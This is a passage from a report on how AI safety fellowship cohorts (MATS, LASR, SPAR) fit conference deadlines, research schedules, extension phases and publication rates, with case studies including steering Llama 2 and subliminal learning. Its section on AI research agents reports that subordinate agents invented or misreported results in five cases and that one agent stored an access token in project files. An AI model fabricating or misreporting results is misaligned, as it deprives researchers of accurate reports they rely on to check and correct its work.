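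Newcomers face another limit at ICLR 2027. Each person may submit only one paper on which no author has published at any of a long list of machine learning venues. To explain the rule, ICLR wrote that about 20% of its 2026 submissions had no author on its list of reviewers. It rejected a quarter of these without full review and accepted the rest at about half the rate of other papers. ICLR acknowledged that the cap could hurt junior researchers who are resubmitting a backlog of good papers after poor-quality reviews.

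Most cohort papers should avoid ICLR's submission cap, because a paper needs only one qualified co-author to be exempt and most mentors have published. Exceptions are most likely at SPAR, where a mentor may be a graduate student without a qualifying paper. A mentee with two rejected papers and no published co-author on either could submit only one to ICLR and would have to find another venue for the second.

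A rushed resubmission to ICLR is also risky because the public record will show the authors' names, even if they withdraw the paper after the deadline or ICLR rejects it. ICLR advises first-time submitters to keep working if they are unsure that everything in the paper is correct. That is good advice for a fellow whose main result appeared a week before the deadline, though following it delays submission by about four months if ICML is the next target.

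### Moving the cohort

The three main-track deadlines are roughly 104, 119 and 142 days apart, assuming NeurIPS stays in early May. A program of 12 or 13 weeks could therefore run three times a year and finish each run in the week of a deadline. LASR's summer cohort would have ended on the day of the ICLR deadline if it had started three weeks earlier. Its winter 2027 cohort would need to start about four weeks later to end around the NeurIPS deadline.

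MATS has just moved to three fellowships a year, but it describes the change as a way to expand capacity and does not mention conferences. Its cohorts end roughly four to seven weeks before a main-track deadline. This may suit fellows with an extension better than ending on the deadline, because they can finish experiments during the program and spend those weeks writing. Fellows who leave are not paid for those weeks.

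A short program can change its dates to include a submission deadline, but it can't fit in the reviews as well. NeurIPS closed its discussion with authors 89 days after the paper deadline. LASR's program lasts 88 days from first day to last, so its fellows could be there for the whole process only if they submitted a finished paper on arrival. ICLR closes its discussion after 54 days, which would leave a LASR team 34 days before submission, including the week for choosing a project.

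A program that allowed one week for choosing a project, 60 days for research and then the full ICLR discussion would need 121 days, or about four months. The same plan for NeurIPS would take 156 days, slightly over five months. A four-month program that starts in July can therefore cover both an ICLR submission and its reviews, while a three-month program can cover only one of the two.

Fellows can also start earlier without a longer residential program. Ha announced a five-week online exploration phase for Nanda's MATS stream, from February 2 to March 6, 2026, with about 32 candidates. About eight would continue to the 12-week research phase in June. Those selected arrived with five weeks of training and could use those weeks to develop ideas with their future mentor. But the NeurIPS deadline fell between the two phases, two months after the first ended, so the extra weeks made ICLR easier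 to reach rather than NeurIPS.

Changing a cohort's dates also has drawbacks. Students are freer in summer, and office space and mentors' own deadlines limit when a program can run. A mentor who is finishing a NeurIPS paper in early May has less time for fellows with the same deadline. Scheduling a whole program around conference deadlines would be odd if only some of its fellows do machine learning experiments. LASR would benefit most from changing its dates because it requires a paper from every team.

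### Sending a workshop paper first

Workshops decide much faster than main tracks. Authors who submit by the suggested date wait at most 31 days for a decision from a NeurIPS workshop, 25 days from an ICLR workshop, and, in 2026, 21 days from an ICML workshop. A fellow can often get an acceptance before the next round of job applications. ICLR accepts work already presented at non-archival workshops, so the fellow can still submit the full paper there.

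Workshop reviews, however, often arrive just too late to improve the next main-track submission. NeurIPS workshops had until September 29, 2026 to notify authors, four days after the ICLR deadline. ICML workshops had until May 15, nine days after the NeurIPS deadline. A team could still submit to both a non-archival workshop and the main track to get an audience and probably an earlier acceptance, but it couldn't use the workshop reviews to improve its main-track submission.

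ICLR workshops fit the sequence better. ICLR requires workshop decisions by February 26, 2027, which leaves about ten weeks before an early-May NeurIPS deadline. A MATS autumn fellow could write a short paper in January, receive comments in February and submit the full version to NeurIPS. But the first main-track decision would then come from NeurIPS in September 2027 rather than from ICML in May. Waiting makes sense if the fellow expects the comments to change the paper substantially, but it is hard to justify if the full paper is already finished in January.

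For LASR's summer 2026 teams, the NeurIPS workshop deadline came after only 33 days of project work. An early deadline can force a team to state its main claim and find out what evidence is missing. But a team that spent a week in late August formatting and polishing a workshop paper had less time to run experiments for the ICLR paper due four weeks later. Workshops are probably most useful when a project already has one small, complete result.

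### Rolling review

*Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR) has no submission deadlines, so a LASR winter team could submit there on April 9, the last day of its program, instead of waiting four weeks for NeurIPS. TMLR publishes safety-related work and lists among its accepted papers for August 2026 one by Katarina Slama and colleagues on whether language models' preferences predict their behavior.

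A team that submits to TMLR at the end of a program still has to answer reviews after the program ends, as it would with a conference, because TMLR needs time to find reviewers. TMLR's public list gives the month a paper was accepted but not the month it was submitted, so it doesn't show how long authors waited. A program can count only on saving four weeks or more before submission.

A journal paper can also lead to a conference presentation. TMLR gives some papers a "Journal to Conference" certification, which makes them eligible for a joint presentation track at NeurIPS, ICLR and ICML. Of roughly the first hundred papers on its August 2026 list, five had this certification and one more had a "Featured" certification, which also confers eligibility, so a fellow can't count on getting either. Even without a certification, an accepted TMLR paper would exempt a newcomer and their future co-authors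 from the one-paper cap, because ICLR includes TMLR among the venues that qualify an author to review.

ACL Rolling Review serves ACL and other conferences on language processing. Authors submit to one of several review cycles a year, receive reviews, and then decide whether to commit the paper and its reviews to a particular conference. They can also revise the paper and resubmit it in a later cycle, where the same reviewers may see it again. The cycles and the conferences both have deadlines, so despite the name, authors can't submit whenever they like, but they do get more chances in a year. ACL Rolling Review suits a project on how language models handle text, but not one on, say, reinforcement learning in simulated robots.

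### Posting a preprint first

A preprint is the only one of these options that a team can reliably finish during almost any program. A LASR winter team could post its paper in early April 2027, before its members leave, and submit a revised version to NeurIPS in May. Employers and other researchers could then read the paper more than five months before NeurIPS is likely to announce its decisions. The preprint's public date also helps if another group publishes a similar result during the wait.

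ICLR allows preprints even during review, so a team can post its paper first and still submit it there, and comments from readers may improve the submission. But the team has to be willing to show its work before any reviewer has checked it. If a reader finds an error, the team can post a correction, but the first version stays available.

The larger risk is that the preprint becomes the final version. Once it is posted, the fellows can show it to employers and the mentor can cite it, so nobody has a strong reason to spend August running extra experiments for reviewers. A program could reduce this risk by asking each team, before posting, to name a target conference and the person who will submit the paper. This takes little effort and would at least show whether anyone intends to continue.

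## How does a project get from a question to a submission?

A fellow who wants to submit a paper at the end of a twelve-week program has about eight weeks for research, because writing usually takes the other four. Two researchers who have supervised many newcomers have published advice on how to spend this time. One is Ethan Perez, who works at Anthropic and has mentored MATS and Astra fellows. His *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research* (2024) applies to experiments on language models outside interpretability. Some of its examples involve long-obsolete models, such as GPT-3.5.

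Neel Nanda's advice is more recent and comes mostly from interpretability research. His *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025) describes the stages of a project, and his *Highly Opinionated Advice on How to Write ML Papers* (2025) covers the writing. Both men generalize from their own experience, which for Nanda includes more than 20 papers, and neither has compared projects that followed the advice with projects that didn't. Still, they do different kinds of research and give similar figures for how long writing takes.

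Neither gives a week-by-week schedule. The last two columns of this table are a rough estimate of how their advice would fit one person working 40 hours a week.

| Stage | Time the mentors advise | Weeks | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing the question | Short if a mentor supplies the problem (Nanda) | 1 | 40 |
| Quick tests | A day or less for each idea (Perez) | 2–3 | 80 |
| Main experiments, baselines and ablations | Most of the project, in runs of up to about 16 hours (Perez) | 4–8 | 200 |
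| Writing, missing experiments and internal review | 2 to 4 weeks or more (Perez); about a month (Nanda) | 9–12 | 160 |

In a ten-week program, losing two weeks would probably cut the main experiments from 200 hours to 120.

### Choosing the question and testing it quickly

Choosing a question can take a long search across a field, or a day if a mentor already has one. Nanda advises people on their first or second project to rely on a mentor and read only a few key papers. He also recommends extending an existing paper. In *How to win a best paper award*, Nicholas Carlini, who works on the security of machine learning systems, says he considers good taste in problems the most important skill for high-impact research. Developing that taste takes more than a week, so it makes sense for a newcomer to use the mentor's judgment.

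Experienced researchers don't always rely on it either. In an interview with Henry Sleight, *How I select alignment research projects*, Perez said that his intuitions about alignment were not particularly strong. He often takes a subject that other people consider important, tries something, and continues if he seems to be making progress.

A subject is still much broader than a question an experiment can answer. Nanda gives, as one example of a starting point, what changes inside a language model when developers train it to chat, which a fellow could study for twelve weeks without finishing. His example of a testable hypothesis is that chat models store a summary of the user's request at the marker that ends the user's turn. A fellow can test this by looking for the summary there, removing it, and seeing whether the answers get worse.

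Nanda calls the work between those two points exploration, and he thinks junior researchers often get stuck there because they believe they should already have a hypothesis. He tells them to run many small experiments and to keep asking whether they are learning enough for the time they spend. Perez gives an order for trying out an idea on a language model, from the cheapest method to the most expensive:

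1. Send 10 to 100 messages to several models in a chat window, and improve the prompt after each mistake.
2. Add examples of the desired answer to the prompt, starting with a handful.
3. Generate many answers to each prompt and keep the best, with another model as the judge.
4. Fine-tune a model on examples of the behavior.
5. Use reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, only as a last resort.

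He would skip a step only for a very strong reason. He hopes a fellow will discuss an idea with him one day and tell him the next day whether it worked. At that pace, a fellow can test perhaps five to ten ideas in two weeks, including some that fail.

A test this small can miss a real effect because the prompt was poor or the model too weak. Before dropping an idea, a fellow should check that the test would have detected the effect if it existed, for example by running the same test on a behavior the model is already known to have.

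### Main experiments, baselines and ablations

Perez recommends keeping frequent experiments to about 16 hours, so that a fellow can start one in the evening, read the results in the morning and prepare the next one during the day. At one round per working day, five weeks allow about 25 rounds, compared with 11 or 12 if every run took three days. The number of rounds matters a lot for newcomers because their first version of an experiment is often wrong.

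His suggestions for shortening runs include using a smaller model, training only a small set of added weights (a method called LoRA), and testing on 300 to 1,000 examples instead of a full dataset. Smaller tests are noisier. For a method that gets about half its answers right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / *n*), where *n* is the number of examples, or about 2.9 percentage points with 300 examples and 1.6 with 1,000. So 300 examples are enough to detect a 20-point improvement but not to reliably confirm a three-point one. A project that depends on a small improvement needs more computing time, and the fellow should know this before week four.

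A baseline is a method that the team compares with its own. Nanda considers it a common mistake to show that a new technique gets decent results without checking whether it beats what people would otherwise use. He also warns that researchers tend to put more effort into their own method than into the baselines, which can make the comparison unintentionally unfair. For a technique that changes a model's behavior, the obvious baseline is to prompt the model to behave differently. If a carefully worded prompt works just as well, reviewers will wonder why anyone needs the technique.

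Ablations test which parts of a method matter by removing them one at a time. Suppose a fellow makes three changes to a standard training method and the combination works. The fellow then needs to test five versions: the standard method, the full new method, and three with one change missing. Repeating this on three models, with three random starting points each, takes 45 runs. At 16 hours per run, these would take 30 days on a single machine. The fellow would have to drop a model or use shorter runs unless they had several machines, in which case they could finish in a week.

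The team also has to check that the main result is real. Nanda recommends reimplementing critical experiments in a different way and verifying at least 75% of the experiments worth mentioning in the paper. For exploratory work, he is skeptical of any result with a p-value above 0.001, rather than the usual 0.05, because someone who has tried dozens of ideas will find a few that look good by chance. Fellows therefore need to record which predictions they made before seeing the data, since this is hard to reconstruct honestly in week eleven.

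### Writing and internal review

Perez says a paper for arXiv usually takes two to four weeks or more to write, with first-time authors at the longer end. Much of that time goes into further experiments, because authors often discover while explaining a result that they have not ruled out another explanation. A fellow who leaves only the last four days for writing will probably find gaps in the evidence too late to fill them. Nanda tells his fellows to start writing a month before a conference deadline.

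Nanda starts by reducing the project to one to three claims, each with the one to three experiments that best support it. He expands these into an outline of the introduction, then an outline of the whole paper, then figures and a full draft. He suggests spending about the same amount of time on each of the abstract, the introduction, the figures and everything else, because most readers don't get past the first three. He is half joking about the proportions, but a newcomer who spends three weeks on the methods section is probably overestimating how many people will read it.

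He also wants feedback at every step, and finds it much faster to comment on an outline than on eight pages of dense prose. Outlines are particularly useful for fellows whose mentors have an hour a week. A mentor can read a one-page outline during a meeting and point out that a claim doesn't follow from the evidence. The same criticism of a finished draft could require a week of rewriting. Perez warns his own collaborators that he may take one to seven days to answer a message, so four weeks of writing might allow only three or four rounds of comments.

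Neither mentor sets aside a fixed time for a final internal review. Reserving the last week seems sensible, so that at least one person who hasn't worked on the project can read the draft and a mentor can check every claim against the figures. Nanda suggests swapping papers with someone who is also writing one. Cohort programs make this easy because dozens of people in the same office have a draft at the same time.

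### How much labor a team has

The next table compares the hours available with the hours needed to write a first paper, assumed to be 160 (four full-time weeks) including the extra experiments. SPAR's rounds last about 13 weeks.

| Team | Total hours | Hours left for research |
|---|---|---|
| One MATS fellow, 10 weeks | 400 | 240 |
| One MATS fellow, 12 weeks | 480 | 320 |
| LASR team of three, 12 weeks | 1,440 | 1,280 |
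| LASR team of four, 12 weeks | 1,920 | 1,760 |
| One SPAR mentee, 5 hours a week | 65 | None |
| One SPAR mentee, 20 hours a week | 260 | 100 |
| Three SPAR mentees, 10 hours a week each | 390 | 230 |

In 240 to 320 hours, one MATS fellow can probably support a single claim using existing models and datasets. Building a new dataset would take much of that time. The project should need only two or three baselines, preferably ones with working code.

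A LASR team has at least four times as many hours for research, so it could build a dataset and test several models on it, or support two or three related claims. Four people can run four experiments at once, but if each experiment runs overnight and depends on the previous result, they still get about 25 rounds in five weeks. A LASR project should therefore have parts that people can do in parallel, such as one baseline per person. A team of four also spends 20 of its 160 weekly hours on coordination if it meets for an hour every day.

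A SPAR mentee who works five hours a week puts in fewer hours over the whole round than a full-time fellow does in two weeks. That is enough time to build one baseline or check one dataset for a larger project, but not to write a conference paper alone, even if someone else has already done the research. Together, three mentees who each work ten hours a week have almost as much time as one MATS fellow in a ten-week program, though they lose some of it each week remembering where they stopped.

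### From a MATS cohort to ACL: steering Llama 2

One well-documented project from MATS's early years produced a method for steering language models without retraining them. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) worked with Llama 2, an open model from Meta that is now several generations old. MATS's profile *Nina Panickssery* places her in the summer 2023 cohort, with Evan Hubinger of Anthropic as her mentor, and describes the paper as a result of the program. MATS's entry for the paper lists four of its six authors as fellows, and Panickssery and colleagues thank the MATS team for its support.

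According to MATS, the cohort had four weeks of remote training, eight weeks of research in Berkeley and a four-month extension. By mid-October 2023, Panickssery had posted two shorter pieces online, one about using the method to expose unwanted behavior and one about datasets on sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The preprint followed in December. If the cohort began in June, the Berkeley phase would have ended around late August, more than three months earlier.

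Work on the paper continued afterwards, and a later version cites a web page accessed on February 9, 2024. The final paper appeared at ACL in Bangkok that August as Rimsky, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024); the proceedings use Panickssery's earlier surname. It won an Outstanding Paper Award and another award in the area of ethics, bias and fairness. The project took a little over a year from the start of the cohort to the conference.

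The method extended an existing one. An earlier technique compared a model's internal activity on a single pair of prompts, but it did not work consistently and its inventors had tested it only on an older model, GPT-2-XL. Panickssery and colleagues used hundreds of pairs. Each pair consisted of the same multiple-choice question followed by two different answers, one that showed a behavior such as sycophancy and one that showed its opposite. They recorded the model's activations, the numbers that it computes at each layer while processing text, at the position of the answer letter. They then averaged the differences:

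$$v_L = \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(p,\,c_+,\,c_-)\in D}\left[a_L(p,c_+) - a_L(p,c_-)\right]$$

Here *D* is the set of questions, *p* is a question, *c*₊ and *c*₋ are its two answers, and *a*_L gives the activations at layer *L*. The vector *v*_L represents the difference between showing the behavior and not showing it. Adding *v*_L to the activations while the model writes a reply should increase the behavior, and subtracting *v*_L should reduce it.

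The team tested seven behaviors with 50 new questions each. In the larger of its two models, the average probability of the answer that accepts human correction or changes rose from 0.57 to 0.83 when the team added the vector and fell to 0.45 when the team subtracted it. The team describes the effect as consistent across behaviors, but sycophancy in the same model fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.60, when adding the vector should have raised it.

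The baselines make the paper more convincing than these results alone would. The team compared steering against a system prompt, an instruction that tells the model how to behave. Steering alone beat the prompt alone on four of the seven behaviors and lost on the other three. Using both beat the prompt alone on five. So the method was more useful as an addition to prompting than as a replacement.

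In a forum post about the work, Turner, a co-author, compared steering with few-shot prompting, where the prompt contains examples of the behavior. The later version of the paper uses system prompts for the comparison because they had worked better in early experiments. This is the kind of strong baseline Nanda recommends. The comparison with fine-tuning is weaker because, as the authors acknowledge, they did not optimize the fine-tuning settings.

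Much of the project suited a short program. Most of the test questions already existed, and anyone could download the models. Computing a vector took less than five minutes on one graphics processor, so the fellows could test every layer of the model to find where steering worked best. The project still needed a lot of people. Four fellows working only on this paper would have had up to 1,280 hours in the eight-week Berkeley phase, close to what a LASR team of three has today.

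### An Anthropic Fellows project: subliminal learning

"Subliminal Learning", a 2025 paper by Alex Cloud and colleagues, appears to have begun as a project in the pilot round of the Anthropic Fellows Program. Anthropic planned to select projects for that round in March 2025, so if the paper did begin there, it went from a question to a public result in less than ten months.

The experiment, as described in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up by other researchers, uses two language models, a teacher and a student. The experimenters tell the teacher to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, then ask it for something unrelated, such as continuations of a list of numbers. They fine-tune the student on the teacher's output, which never mentions the trait. The student sometimes picks up the trait anyway, and may respond with enthusiasm for cats when asked about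 its favorite animal.

Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and the GPT-4.1 models, which they fine-tuned through OpenAI's public interface, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Another group reproduced it in one of Google's Gemma models the same year. This is close to an ideal project for a short program because the result was surprising and easy to explain, and the experiment needed little more than generated text and a way to fine-tune on it.

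The public interface probably saved a lot of engineering, but it made the result harder to explain. OpenAI does not reveal how it fine-tunes models, so the follow-up had to focus on open ones. According to its title, the effect comes from LoRA, a method that trains a small set of added weights. If so, traits still transfer, but the transfer may depend on the student's training method and matter less for models that companies train in other ways.

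LoRA is also one of the shortcuts Perez recommends for faster experiments. His advice is still sensible for the first eight weeks of a project, when speed matters most. But before writing, a team should repeat its main result at least once without LoRA. For a small model this might take a few extra days, and it would show whether the finding applies to language models in general or only to those trained with LoRA.

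### What AI agents speed up

An AI agent is a language model that carries out long tasks on its own, using tools such as a code editor and a web browser. In 2026, agents can do most of the engineering in a typical cohort project, but they are much worse at deciding what to do with the results.

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave an agent running on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS 2026 but had not yet made public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike its training data. The agent had six days for each question, $3,000 for model use, and GPUs for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then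 graded the agent's papers as conference reviewers would, giving one 2 out of 6 (reject) and the other 1 out of 6 (strong reject).

The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. People stepped in mainly to fix a fault in the software that ran the agents, extend the deadline by a day and ask for clearer writing. This surprised several of the people involved. Nine of the 11 collaborators who made a prediction beforehand expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve.

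The failures began at the quick-test stage. The original authors thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own early ones. But the agents rejected them after tests on small or artificial datasets, and settled for less ambitious claims. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration and stopped after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

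The agents also responded badly to criticism. Each agent could send drafts to AI reviewers, including one that saw only the finished paper and a NeurIPS review form. That reviewer never recommended acceptance in about fifteen rounds, and it raised many of the objections that human experts later made. The agents answered by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, when they needed to run a different experiment. Both final papers also exceeded the nine-page limit, so NeurIPS would have rejected them without review.

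Kirgis and colleagues repeated the question about tables with another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in the software OpenAI built for it. This agent found a real dataset, whereas the first had relied mostly on artificial ones. But it spent its $3,000 budget in just over two days, mostly on trying out ideas, leaving little for the main experiments. Its results were again too weak to support a new contribution, so the problems don't seem to come only from one model or one piece of software.

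Two projects are a small sample. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had already answered the same questions their own way, which may have made them harsher. The team acknowledges that some of its core members are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without human help, and it released the reviews and logs so that others can check its interpretation. The scores were low enough that mild bias probably doesn't explain them. Newer models may do better, and the team plans to test some.

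The agents' weaknesses also matter less for many cohort projects than for the two in the experiment. Kirgis and colleagues note that their results may not apply to incremental questions that need less creativity. A fellow who is extending a known method, and who has a fixed list of baselines and a mentor to choose the question, could give the agents more of the work.

Agents change which skills a fellow needs most. In 2024, Perez gave 70% of the weight in judging his collaborators to getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% to implementation speed alone, and 20% to choosing the project's direction. He weighted execution even more heavily for newcomers. An agent can now supply much of the implementation speed, so those weights are probably out of date. A fellow who can tell whether a failed test was fair, or which of twenty criticisms is fatal, now adds more to a project than one who only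 writes code fast.

Handing work to an agent also creates new work. Kirgis and colleagues found five cases in which a subordinate agent invented or misreported results. The main agent caught all five, but only after the researchers told it to double-check. One agent also saved an access token, which works like a password, in its project files. A fellow who uses agents for the main experiments should use some of the saved time to rerun the most important results and read the code behind them. AI reviews are useful for listing a draft's weaknesses, but the mentor should decide which ones matter. One AI reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts of papers that the human experts later rejected, and the agents relied too heavily on its reviews.

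## What does an extension phase add?

A MATS fellow who writes a paper within a ten-week program has only about 240 hours left for research. An extension phase gives selected fellows more paid months to finish. At MATS it now lasts six to twelve months, and MATS estimates that fellows spend about 60% of their total time there in extensions. That estimate is plausible, because if three-quarters of fellows stay for another 26 weeks, the average fellow spends 12 weeks in the main program and 19.5 in an extension.

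### How fellows get an extension

According to MATS, applicants need a strong research project and their mentor's endorsement. Reviewers also assess, double-blind, the work fellows produced for the main program's two milestones, which have usually been a research plan and a poster.

The mentor's endorsement probably counts most. Under earlier terms, MATS told fellows that its leaders would usually defer to the mentor. This is sensible, since a mentor knows better than any reviewer whether a project is working. But an extension also gives the mentor another six months of free help, which is a reason to endorse a project that is only moderately promising.

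MATS says it accepted about 80% of applicants to its extension in recent cohorts. It describes the extension as being for fellows who show promise as independent researchers, whereas *What I like about MATS and Research Management* describes it as open to anyone who meets "a minimum standard". The second description seems to fit the acceptance rate better.

MATS is inconsistent about what the 80% refers to. In its FAQ, MATS gives it as the share of applicants who receive an extension, but in its autumn 2026 announcement, it said that over 80% of all fellows receive one. In January 2026, MATS had put the share of all fellows at about 75%. If 80% of applicants are accepted and 75% of all fellows continue, about 94% of fellows must apply.

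The terms have changed a lot since spring 2024, the extension for which MATS has published the most detail.

| | Spring 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 4 months | 6 months, with the option to apply for 6 more |
| Who finds the money | The fellow, usually from an outside grantmaker | MATS |
| Selection | Mentor's endorsement, a funded grant and a research plan that alumni and contractors reviewed | Mentor's endorsement and double-blind review of the main program's milestones |
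| Applicants accepted | 36 of 50 (72%) | About 80% |
| Location | London 16, Berkeley 4, remote 16 | Mainly London for the autumn cohort; also Berkeley, other hubs or remote |

The change in funding probably helps fellows most. In 2024 they generally applied to two grantmakers, the Long-Term Future Fund or Open Philanthropy. MATS's *Program Overview* shows that fellows in the winter 2024–25 cohort still needed an outside grant. Under later terms, fellows had to secure the money midway through the main program, when many had few results to put in an application. According to *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, funding became a greater obstacle to a career in alignment during the program.

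During the extension, MATS now arranges $7,680 a month for each fellow's stipend and housing and $8,000 a month for computing. These figures come from MATS's *Summer 2022*, a page about an early cohort that also lists the autumn 2026 terms. Six months therefore cost about $94,000 for a fellow who uses the whole computing budget, and a year costs twice that. The main program's computing budget is similar, at $2,000 a week per fellow, according to MATS's *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

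Fellows no longer lose research time to grant applications or risk going unpaid while a slow grantmaker decides. The drawback is that no outside funder judges whether each project deserves more money. MATS benefits when its fellows publish, so it has more reason than a grantmaker would to give a doubtful project another six months.

London became the usual base partly because of visas. MATS said in 2024 that foreign researchers could get permission to do independent research in the UK for up to six months, while the US typically limited visitors to three. The autumn 2026 extension also runs primarily from London, according to MATS. MATS does not offer visa support there, and a foreign fellow staying a full year would presumably need a different kind of visa.

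Under the current terms, fellows need their mentor's approval to work remotely. In the 2024 MATS extension, 16 of 36 fellows (44%) worked from London, and as many worked remotely. MATS states that most fellows in that extension continued in London, but this is true only of those who used an office.

### Less mentoring, more research management

Mentors usually meet fellows less often during an extension and expect them, after ten or twelve weeks of supervision, to make more decisions alone. Former fellows advised their successors to prepare for a mentor who is sometimes absent and to agree in advance on how much help to expect.

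Research managers take over some of that work. In spring 2024, MATS expanded its London team to two full-time research managers and offered their help to every fellow by default. The managers held weekly meetings, helped fellows prepare conference submissions and worked more closely with mentors than before. Fellows found research management more useful in the extension than in the main program, and MATS attributes much of the difference to mentors being less involved.

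Fellows in 2024 valued the emotional support and the help getting more out of their remaining mentor meetings. Both help someone working alone on a paper for months, but they don't replace a mentor who can spot a flaw in an experiment. A fellow whose main result is still uncertain when the extension starts therefore needs both a research manager and an explicit commitment from their mentor.

Junior fellows who had seldom worked with a manager were often unsure what to ask their research managers for, and MATS concluded that the managers should give more direct guidance. It also found that fellows tended to focus on experiments and neglect planning, and that many would benefit from milestones tied to conference deadlines.

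In one case, new fellows were extending a former fellow's research without knowing that person, and MATS estimated that an early introduction could have saved several weeks. A research manager who follows many projects is well placed to notice such overlaps. But MATS thought it would be hard to catch them across whole cohorts, and it expected mentors to point out relevant earlier work too.

The role has since become more specialized. *About my Job* describes the work of a research manager in London in 2025, which was mostly on the extension phase. MATS has also advertised for someone to run the extension from day to day. *Extension Program Manager* lists the job's duties, which include onboarding new cohorts, supporting selection and working with research managers on handovers. Handovers matter because a fellow may move from Berkeley to London between the two phases and have to explain a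 half-finished project to someone new.

### The spring 2024 extension

The extension ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024, after a ten-week program with 63 fellows. Fifty fellows applied for the extension and MATS accepted 36, so 57% of the cohort continued.

Almost all of the fellows who applied for the extension did so because they wanted to continue their research. They felt they had only begun to build momentum in the ten weeks and that their results were far from publishable. They described the main program as a time to learn about the field and start projects. The extra months were for finishing experiments and turning results into papers, with fewer events and other commitments. One fellow, Sara Price, thought the extension was the most valuable part of MATS because it also gave her more freedom to explore and to work with people in other streams.

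At the end of the main program, over 60% of fellows considered their publication record an obstacle to a career in alignment, according to the program's retrospective.

The NeurIPS deadline fell on May 22, about seven weeks into the extension. At 40 hours a week, a fellow could put in roughly 290 more hours by then, more than doubling the research time from the main program. The deadline for an ICML workshop on interpretability came a week later. The extension had almost no formal structure, and these dates became important milestones for many fellows.

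A four-month extension was still too short to cover the review process. NeurIPS reviews probably arrived after the extension had ended, so fellows who submitted in May would have had to answer them in August without MATS's support. A six-month extension fits better. MATS's winter 2027 fellows could continue from late April to late October, which would cover a NeurIPS submission, the discussion period and probably the decision.

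About equal numbers of fellows said their output fell short of, met or exceeded their original goals. Nobody dropped out, which is a decent result given that almost half the participants worked remotely. But only 16 fellows completed the final survey, and most of them had worked in the London office, so it may well have missed fellows who struggled alone at home.

### How many of them published?

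MATS reported conflicting publication rates in its summary and main text. In the summary, 75% of fellows published their results in some form, which could mean a paper, a forum post or code, and 57% *of those* had work accepted at a conference, which would be 43% of all fellows. In the main text, 57% of *all* fellows published a peer-reviewed paper.

The lower figure is probably correct. The numbers seem to come from a follow-up survey about five months after the extension, which 18 of the 36 fellows answered. Ten out of 18 would be 56% and eleven would be 61%, so 57% can't be a share of all the respondents, and no count out of 36 gives 57% either. But eight out of 14 is 57%, and 14 out of 18 is 78%, which is close to "around 75%". If the 57% is a share of those 14, eight respondents had work accepted at a conference, or 44% of those who replied. This is a reconstruction from rounded percentages,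 and MATS may have counted some other way.

The survey has no data on the other 18 fellows. If eight respondents had an accepted paper, the acceptance rate for the whole cohort could be between 22% (if none of the others had one) and 72% (if all of them did). Fellows with good news are probably more likely to answer such a survey, so the true rate may well be below 44%. MATS considers the results consistent with what its staff had observed and heard informally.

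Even the 44% may include workshop papers, since MATS does not separate them from main-track papers. But the survey data are from early December 2024. Authors who submitted to NeurIPS in May, were rejected in the autumn and resubmitted to ICLR would still have been waiting for ICLR's decision, so a later count could be higher.

### Fellows who stayed and fellows who stopped

MATS has since tracked its alumni's publications. The table uses counts from MATS's *Do application features predict post-program publications?*, part of an unsigned analysis from May 2026. The table groups fellows by the latest phase they completed. This assumes that "5.1" in the data means an extension, as it did when MATS wrote about the 2024 extension.

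| Main program | Published, among fellows who stopped | Published, among fellows who continued |
|---|---|---|
| Winter 2023–24 | 14 of 26 (54%) | 19 of 25 (76%) |
| Summer 2024 | 26 of 42 (62%) | 31 of 33 (94%) |
| Winter 2024–25 | 19 of 27 (70%) | 37 of 46 (80%) |
| Summer 2025 | 10 of 21 (48%) | 47 of 75 (63%) |

In all four cohorts, fellows with an extension were more likely to have published than those without one. Across the cohorts, 75% of those with an extension had at least one publication, compared with 59% of the others. A gap of that size is unlikely to be due to chance. Extensions have also become common. The table lists 96 fellows for summer 2025, and 75 of them had one.

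The tracker is incomplete, though. It lists 25 people under the spring 2024 extension, but 36 took part. Some of the missing 11 may have returned for a later cohort, in which case the analysis would count them there. The page also doesn't separate conference papers from preprints.

We can't attribute the whole gap to the extension. MATS chose these fellows because their mentors endorsed them and their projects looked strong, so they might have published more even without it. They also had at least four extra months of paid research. If that time led to more papers, it is a benefit of the extension, but other funding might have paid for the same months.

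Fellows also decide whether to apply for the extension. Some who stop have run out of ideas, while others have a job offer or are returning to a doctorate. A fellow in a policy stream may never have planned a machine learning paper. A strong fellow who leaves for a company that publishes little would lower the publication rate of those who stopped and make the extension look more effective than it is.

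Reviewers' scores for research plans are unlikely to explain much of the gap. MATS's *Is SRP/FRP a useful program-quality signal?* compares these scores with whether fellows later published. The rank correlation, which runs from –1 to 1, was 0.08 for the winter 2024–25 cohort and –0.03 for summer 2025. Choosing fellows by these scores would therefore have identified future authors about as well as choosing at random. The scores also correlated only weakly with mentors' ratings of the same fellows, at 0.23 and 0.11. Mentors' endorsements may predict publication better, but the analysis doesn't test this.

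The difference nearly disappears in a third-quarter 2025 survey of MATS alumni. Among respondents from the first three cohorts in the table, 11 of the 27 who had stopped (41%) and 15 of the 36 who had continued into the extension (42%) reported a paper at a top conference. These figures are based on percentages in an analysis by MATS and exclude the summer 2025 cohort because its extension had barely begun.

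With so few respondents, the survey could easily miss a real difference of 20 percentage points. Alumni also chose whether to respond, and MATS (2026) warns that those who did tend to be engaged and successful. Someone who stopped after ten weeks and never published has little reason to fill in the form. So the survey doesn't disprove the tracker's result, but it leaves open the possibility that extensions mostly produce more preprints and workshop papers, with a much smaller effect on main-track papers.

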